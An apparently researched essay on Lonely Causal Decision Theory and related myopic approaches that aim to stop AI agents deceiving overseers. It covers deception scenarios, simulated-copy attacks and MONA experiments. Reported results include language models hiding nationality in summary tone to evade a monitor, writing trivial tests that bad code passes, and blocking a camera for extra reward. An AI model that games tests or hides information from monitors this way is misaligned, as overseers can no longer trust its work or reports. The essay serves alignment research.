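One commenter thought it strange to call an agent myopic when it still planned for effects far in the future. In reply, the authors suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia", and argued that the agent should be just myopic enough to avoid deception while still being able to plan where planning was harmless. The commenter found these names better but still misleading. Another commenter noted that the post defines myopia as not thinking far ahead, although an agent imitating HCH would have to think about distant consequences whenever HCH did. The reply was that an imitator considers those consequences only to predict HCH's answer and has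 no interest in bringing them about.

LCDT limits which causal paths an agent can take into account, not how far ahead it can look, so "myopia" is a poor name for it. Whether this limit is enough to prevent deception depends on the paths that remain.

### The goalkeeper

Holtman gave an example of deception that might remain after LCDT's cut. A football-playing robot close to the goal is choosing whether to kick left or right, and the goalkeeper has to pick a side before seeing the kick. The robot kicks better to the left, so the goalkeeper expects a left kick and tends to go that way. The robot may then do best by kicking right, which Holtman regarded as a form of deception that LCDT was supposed to prevent.

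Some illustrative numbers show when this would happen. Suppose the goalkeeper saves 40% of kicks to the left after going left, 60% of kicks to the right after going right, and none after going the wrong way. If the goalkeeper goes left with probability *q*, the robot's chances of scoring are

$$P(\text{score} \mid \text{left}) = 1 - 0.4q$$

$$P(\text{score} \mid \text{right}) = 1 - 0.6(1 - q)$$

The two kicks are equally likely to score at *q* = 0.6. If the goalkeeper goes left 80% of the time, a kick to the left scores with probability 0.68 and a kick to the right with probability 0.88, so the robot kicks right.

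A commenter in the thread pointed out that LCDT has no causal link to cut here, because the robot and the goalkeeper choose at the same time and the robot's kick does not affect the goalkeeper's decision. The prior over the robot's own action is therefore irrelevant, and an LCDT robot chooses exactly as a CDT robot would. Holtman accepted the correction and added a note to the original comment. The prior would matter only if the two played repeatedly and the goalkeeper learned from earlier kicks.

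Collman raised a different objection, that the robot would still kick left most of the time because that is its equilibrium strategy, the mixture of kicks that a goalkeeper cannot exploit. With the numbers above, the robot would kick left 60% of the time. Holtman had been thinking of a robot that calculates a single best kick. To learn the mixture, a robot would need repeated games in which the goalkeeper punished predictable play, and LCDT would remove that punishment from the robot's model.

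In a repeated game, a CDT robot might kick left in several unimportant matches to draw the goalkeeper that way, and then kick right in the final. An LCDT robot would never do this, because it does not count the goalkeeper's later decisions as effects of its earlier kicks. It could still take advantage of a false expectation that it had created by accident. Holtman conceded that "deception" usually means planting a false belief and exploiting it later, and LCDT rules out planting one for that purpose. Holtman concluded that LCDT can suppress deceptive policies, but not in every situation, and that limiting an agent's time horizon or heavily discounting its future rewards would be about as useful and as imperfect.

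### Simulated copies

One further scenario does lead to deception in the narrow sense. A commenter, who credited James Lucassen with the idea, imagined a hostile agent that runs 1,000 simulations of an LCDT agent and rewards the copies for whatever action it wants the original to take. If the original cannot tell whether it is one of the copies, it may take that action in the hope of a reward. The cut does not prevent this, because a simple program can check each copy's action and give the reward, so no decision node lies on the path from action to reward.

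The commenter noted that this could also bring back the problem LCDT was meant to solve in the deception problem. Take the version with one training node and one deployment node, and suppose the agent thinks each equally likely if it is not a simulation. Defecting is then better by 2 on average. Now let the simulations reward cooperation with *r*, let defecting in a simulation earn nothing, and let the agent think it equally likely to be the original or any of the copies. It cooperates if

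$$\frac{1000}{1001}\, r > \frac{1}{1001} \times 2$$

which is to say, if *r* is greater than 0.002. A very small simulated reward would be enough to make the real agent behave well in front of its overseer.

This requires the agent to care about rewards it receives inside a simulation, and to take seriously the possibility that somebody is running one. The underlying difficulty can arise without a hostile agent. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a variant of the button puzzle in which the agent is unsure which step it has reached. An LCDT agent would also refrain from pressing in this variant, because the penalty reaches it directly, with no other agent's decision in between for LCDT to cut off.

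The commenter suggested either giving the agent better prior beliefs, which some kinds of trained model might already have, or using a different decision theory. Better priors would leave LCDT unchanged, but developers would then rely on both the cut and the agent's beliefs about its own situation to keep it from deceiving them.

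## Whether an LCDT agent could be useful, and could be built

### Work that depends on people

The cut removes an agent's helpful influence over people as well as its harmful influence. Shimi and Hubinger give the example of an agent that chooses between two actions, one of which a human wants. The human sees the choice and gives the agent 1 unit of utility for the wanted action and 0 for the other. A CDT agent that knows what the human wants will do it. An LCDT agent deletes the arrow from its action to the human's response. If its prior gives the wanted action a probability of *p*, it expects *p* units whichever action it takes, so it has no reason to choose the wanted action even if it knows which one that is. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* that such an agent could not even ask someone to open a door.

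If a simple program checks the action instead of a human, there is no arrow to cut, and an LCDT agent chooses as a CDT agent would. Holtman drew the same distinction for reinforcement learning. If a person in the agent's environment hands out the rewards, a random policy scores as well as any other in the agent's altered model, so the agent is useless for economic purposes. LCDT may work very well if the rewards come from a sensor that nobody has labelled as an agent, and it would also weaken any incentive to manipulate bystanders into helping.

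This does not rule out training an LCDT agent on human ratings. The utility in these problems is what the agent itself wants, and training can adjust an agent that does not care about its ratings. The difficulty arises when the agent's own goal is to win a person's approval, or to get anything else that a person must decide to give.

An LCDT agent that gets its utility without anyone's help can still do a lot of damage. Suppose it gains 0.01 by leaving a box in the road, and loses 1,000 if a driver decides to swerve into a ditch to avoid the box. The agent treats the driver's decision as fixed, so it expects the same loss from swerving whether or not it leaves the box there. It therefore leaves the box, and would do so however large the loss was. Collman concluded that an LCDT agent would behave unacceptably with almost any goal, in almost any environment where its actions could have bad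 side effects on people.

### An agent that only imitates

Hubinger's answer was to give the agent the single goal of outputting whatever HCH, the idealised human with simulated helpers, would output. The agent's utility depends only on the gap between its output and HCH's, and it can close that gap without influencing anyone. It has no other goal to pursue at people's expense, and it will not delete itself to free up memory, because HCH would not do that. The agent is useful because it reproduces HCH's output, so if HCH would produce a good engineering design, the agent will too.

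The imitation agent does not share HCH's goals, even when it has to model HCH's long-term planning to predict the answer. It also does not choose today's answer to make tomorrow's easier to predict. Shimi inferred that the agent has no reason of its own to deceive anyone, though it will reproduce any deception in the process it imitates. Hubinger thought HCH was probably safe to imitate, but Shimi was less convinced.

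Shimi and Hubinger expected some benefit even if HCH were deceptive. They argued that the agent would have to model HCH explicitly to imitate it, and that people could learn more from that model than from a network trained merely to act like HCH. Collman saw no reason to expect this, because the agent needs to run HCH but doesn't need to understand it. Its causal model might be a single opaque box that turns questions into answers. Shimi thought that a competitive agent would have to split its model of the human into more parts, and that people would at least know which part of the causal model represented the human. Collman was sympathetic but doubted that learned causal models would be intuitive by default.

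Holtman worried that small errors in the agent's model of a human would grow as simulated humans consulted one another. Collman thought this might be manageable if the model estimated its own reliability accurately. The agent would then become less certain as the chain of consultations got longer, rather than confidently wrong.

### Whether imitation only moves the problem

In November 2021, Hubinger defended this approach again in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), which outlines a plan for making advanced AI safe with existing machine-learning methods. The plan begins by identifying a natural class of agents that can do everything people want from advanced AI but never deceive. Hubinger's best guess was myopic agents.

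Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose pessimism Hubinger was answering, thought this first step was the hard part. If an AI designs a molecular machine that has to work for days, the design must bring about particular effects well into the future. Producing such a design takes far-sighted reasoning, whatever kind of components do the reasoning. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, expected Yudkowsky to say that imitation moves this reasoning into HCH, which then becomes either dangerous or, more realistically, not capable enough.

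The commenter dxu, arguing from a model of Yudkowsky's view, described this as a dilemma. If the imitated process would sometimes deceive people, a faithful imitator will too. If the imitation is too rough to reproduce the deception, it will probably also miss the planning ability that made the process worth imitating, because deception and planning both come from reasoning about how to achieve goals.

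Hubinger agreed that imitating a deceptive process produces deception, and answered that developers should imitate only processes that are not deceptive. They would still need the imitator because the suitable processes, such as HCH, are far too costly to run directly. Hubinger also suspected that HCH was not capable enough for the most important tasks, and suggested a stronger goal, which is to output the hypothesis *h* that maximises

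$$P_{\text{HCH}}(h) \times P(\text{data} \mid h)$$

where the first term is how plausible HCH finds the hypothesis before seeing the data. Hubinger considered this safe for a myopic agent to optimise, though not for a non-myopic one.

dxu replied that this still assumes there is a process both powerful and free of deception, and that finding one may be most of the problem. That seems right. LCDT is meant to stop the imitator from adding deception of its own, which is worth having, but it offers no help in choosing what to imitate.

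Yudkowsky also expected that imitations of a person would be imperfect, and that running enough of them to do vast amounts of work would be fatal. Hubinger accepted this as an objection to training a model to act like someone and then amplifying it. Such a model might have its own goals that happened to produce similar behaviour. Hubinger's proposal requires a model that is actually trying to match the person's output, so it depends on whether developers can obtain one.

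### Agents inside the simulation

Even with a safe process to imitate, an LCDT agent has to decide how to simulate it. Collman pointed out that an accurate simulation of HCH presumably contains parts that count as agents, since HCH consists of people. The LCDT agent ignores any effect it has through those parts.

For example, suppose that matching HCH has a utility of 1, and that an adjustment to the simulation raises the chance of a match from 0.5 to 0.9 but lowers utility by 0.1. Suppose also that the adjustment works entirely by changing how one simulated person reasons. Making the adjustment then has an expected utility of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for leaving the simulation alone. An LCDT agent whose prior gives the adjustment a probability of ½ expects a 0.7 chance of matching either way, so it values the adjustment at 0.6 and leaving the simulation alone at 0.7, and it keeps the worse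 simulation.

Hubinger called this a real concern. Hubinger saw a problem with running agents internally, but not with the goal of imitating one, so an LCDT agent would try to predict HCH without running any agents. That might well be safer, but it might be impossible to do efficiently. Hubinger thought the underlying difficulty was how an agent should divide its own decision into smaller computations and recognise which of them are agents, which is a problem for every theory based on CDT.

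Collman did not see how the simulation as a whole could avoid being an agent. If it gives the same answer as a person to every question, it behaves like an agent whatever its parts are. A programmer could describe it as a collection of non-agent parts, but could describe a human the same way. If that description were enough to exempt something from the cut, it would exempt people too, and LCDT would protect nobody.

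Collman added that an agent that never aims to create other agents could still create them by accident, while improving a part of its simulation that was not yet an agent. An LCDT agent would have difficulty avoiding this because it is indifferent to its influence on agents. Collman suggested a hierarchy in which an LCDT agent keeps its links to LCDT agents at higher levels and cuts all others, but doubted that it would work.

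### Who labels the agents

The test problems come with every decision node already labelled. In a real system, something has to supply the labels, and Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that LCDT's guarantees disappear if the labels are wrong. Suppose that in the earlier deployment example, the agent's diagram shows the person deciding on deployment as a network of neurons, with no part labelled as an agent. The agent then has no links to cut, so it behaves well until deployment, as a CDT agent does.

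Shimi and Hubinger hoped that a capable model would learn the concept of an agent anyway. Large language models might, since they have to reproduce many texts that rely on it. Another suggestion was to train the AI to copy how people attribute beliefs and intentions. People tend to see agents where there are none, so the AI would cut too many causal links rather than too few. That error is safer, but each thing wrongly labelled an agent limits what the AI can do.

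Holtman noted that one variable in a learned model may describe a large part of the environment, including vases, conveyor belts and people. Designers might split that variable to separate out the people. Holtman thought that LCDT could still suppress some manipulation even if the labels were imperfect. This is plausible for an agent that does not choose its own labels. However, a training process that rewards results might favour world models that describe people as mechanisms, because these give the agent more ways to achieve its goals. The explanatory post written under Hubinger's mentorship raised this possibility but did not resolve it.

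### The world model and the training

The definition of LCDT also doesn't specify where the world model comes from. Holtman listed hand-coding, machine learning and a mixture of the two. According to the explanatory post, if developers give the imitation agent a working simulation of HCH, LCDT does little more than copy its output, and the safety problem lies with whatever produced the simulation. The post also argues that if the agent has to build the simulation itself, it must deliberately try to improve its own later thinking, and LCDT gives it no reason to do so.

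Byrnes similarly worried that a prior that prevents long-term plans would also prevent the agent from thinking through hard problems, since that takes many steps, including gathering background knowledge. Shimi agreed that this was an issue for an agent that solves problems directly, but expected an imitator to be able to think problems through as part of its simulation.

Ordinary training could build the world model instead, without the agent choosing to learn anything. But LCDT does not restrict the training process. The explanatory post suggested that training might produce an inaccurate diagram whose errors cancel those of the decision rule. The agent would then follow LCDT exactly but might still deceive people.

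Training also has to produce an agent that uses LCDT. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked why a system trained to imitate HCH would not acquire HCH's long-term goals, given that it has to do HCH's long-term planning. Hubinger agreed that such training alone would most likely produce a model with the wrong goal. The November plan therefore adds tools for inspecting a model's internal structure. Developers would use them to steer the model into the safe class before it was capable of deception, and then check that each further round of training kept it there.

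In the post, the hardest step is finding a way to tell whether a non-deceptive model belongs to the safe class. In the comments, Hubinger said the hardest part was keeping training from tipping a model into strategic deception, and that the post had meant the same thing. LCDT helps only by describing what the inspectors should look for. Shimi and Hubinger had already suggested checking both a model's decision rule and its labelled diagram, but noted that a model could be myopic without following LCDT and so fail the check.

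By then Hubinger regarded LCDT as a proof of concept, showing that an optimising system that only imitates HCH is possible. Hubinger did not expect the final solution to look much like LCDT, because specifying what an agent is makes the rule complicated, and training may be less likely to find complicated rules. Hubinger hoped for a simpler class of agents that care only about their next output.

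Collman agreed that LCDT removes the incentives it is meant to remove, but expected it to be "too broken to do anything useful". The two assessments are partly compatible, since a proof of concept need not be practical. But Hubinger's example is an LCDT agent that would successfully imitate HCH, and Collman's objection about simulated agents casts doubt on whether such an agent would work. Nobody appears to have built an LCDT agent, or a toy version, that could help settle the question.

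### Forecasts that change what they predict

The idea is now discussed mainly as one option among several for AI systems that make predictions. In *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Arun considers models that care only about rewards they will receive soon. Asked about an election three months away, such a model may give an answer that looks impressive now instead of an accurate one. Arun proposes asking it in August what it will predict in September, in September what it will predict in October, and in October who will win. Developers would reward each forecast according to how well it matches the next one, and the last according to how well it matches the result.

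A forecast can also bring about what it predicts. In one of Arun's scenarios, AI companies ask whether their competitors will keep to cautious schedules, hear that they probably won't, and so speed up. Citing *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Arun mentions LCDT models as a possible remedy because they ignore the direct effect of their predictions on other agents. Arun adds that the remedies in that work have problems and would need to be modified somewhat to fit recursive forecasting.

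The prior is probably one of those problems. Suppose that companies race with probability 0.95 if the model forecasts a race and 0.2 if it forecasts caution, and that the model gets 1 for being right. A CDT model forecasts a race, because it will then be right 95% of the time instead of 80%. An LCDT model whose prior gives probability *π* to forecasting a race expects one with probability

$$0.95\pi + 0.2(1 - \pi) = 0.2 + 0.75\pi$$

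whatever it says. It forecasts a race if this is above ½, which means if *π* is above 0.4. The model no longer picks the forecast that is easiest to make come true, but its forecast still changes what happens, and which forecast it gives depends on a prior that nobody knows how to set.

### MONA, a myopic method that researchers have tested

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a different kind of myopia at Google DeepMind. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a way of training an agent. It does not install a decision rule, so the experiments do not test LCDT. The agent learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

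$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

in its current situation *s*, where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Training takes no account of the rewards that actually follow, so the agent's foresight has to come from the overseer.

The method targets schemes that take two or more steps to earn an undeserved reward. In one experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues made up the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

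With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and scored higher than it could have without using nationality. The monitor detected almost none of this, giving penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The model trained with MONA also avoided penalties, but its score was about the best possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed the nationalities in the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not. They ran each method five times.

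In the second experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which bad code could pass. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA models earned less reward in training on average but did better on separate, high-quality tests. In the third experiment, a simulated agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, but could earn extra reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. An agent trained to look only one step ahead did not learn to do this, while agents trained to look further ahead did.

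LCDT would also discourage the loan model from leaving a hidden message, because the message works by influencing the model's own later decision. But if designers had labelled the monitor as an agent, an LCDT model would have had no reason to satisfy it either.

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the later decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the agent learned to pass nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned. *MONA* therefore recommends that overseers judge whether a plan seems good, without observing how it turns out. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) explores how to automate this judgement, using one trained model to estimate the probability that the agent is behaving as intended and another to estimate the probability that it is cheating. The reward is the difference between the two estimates.

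Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because it can reduce performance and developers could still catch most cheating in other ways. They also warn that MONA removes only the incentive that training creates, so a model that has acquired goals of its own might still pursue them over many steps. They prove that a MONA agent keeps an incentive to control the approval it receives, for instance by making a bad action look promising to a human rater. An LCDT agent would have no such incentive if the rater were labelled as an agent, but for the same reason it would not try to earn the rater's approval honestly.
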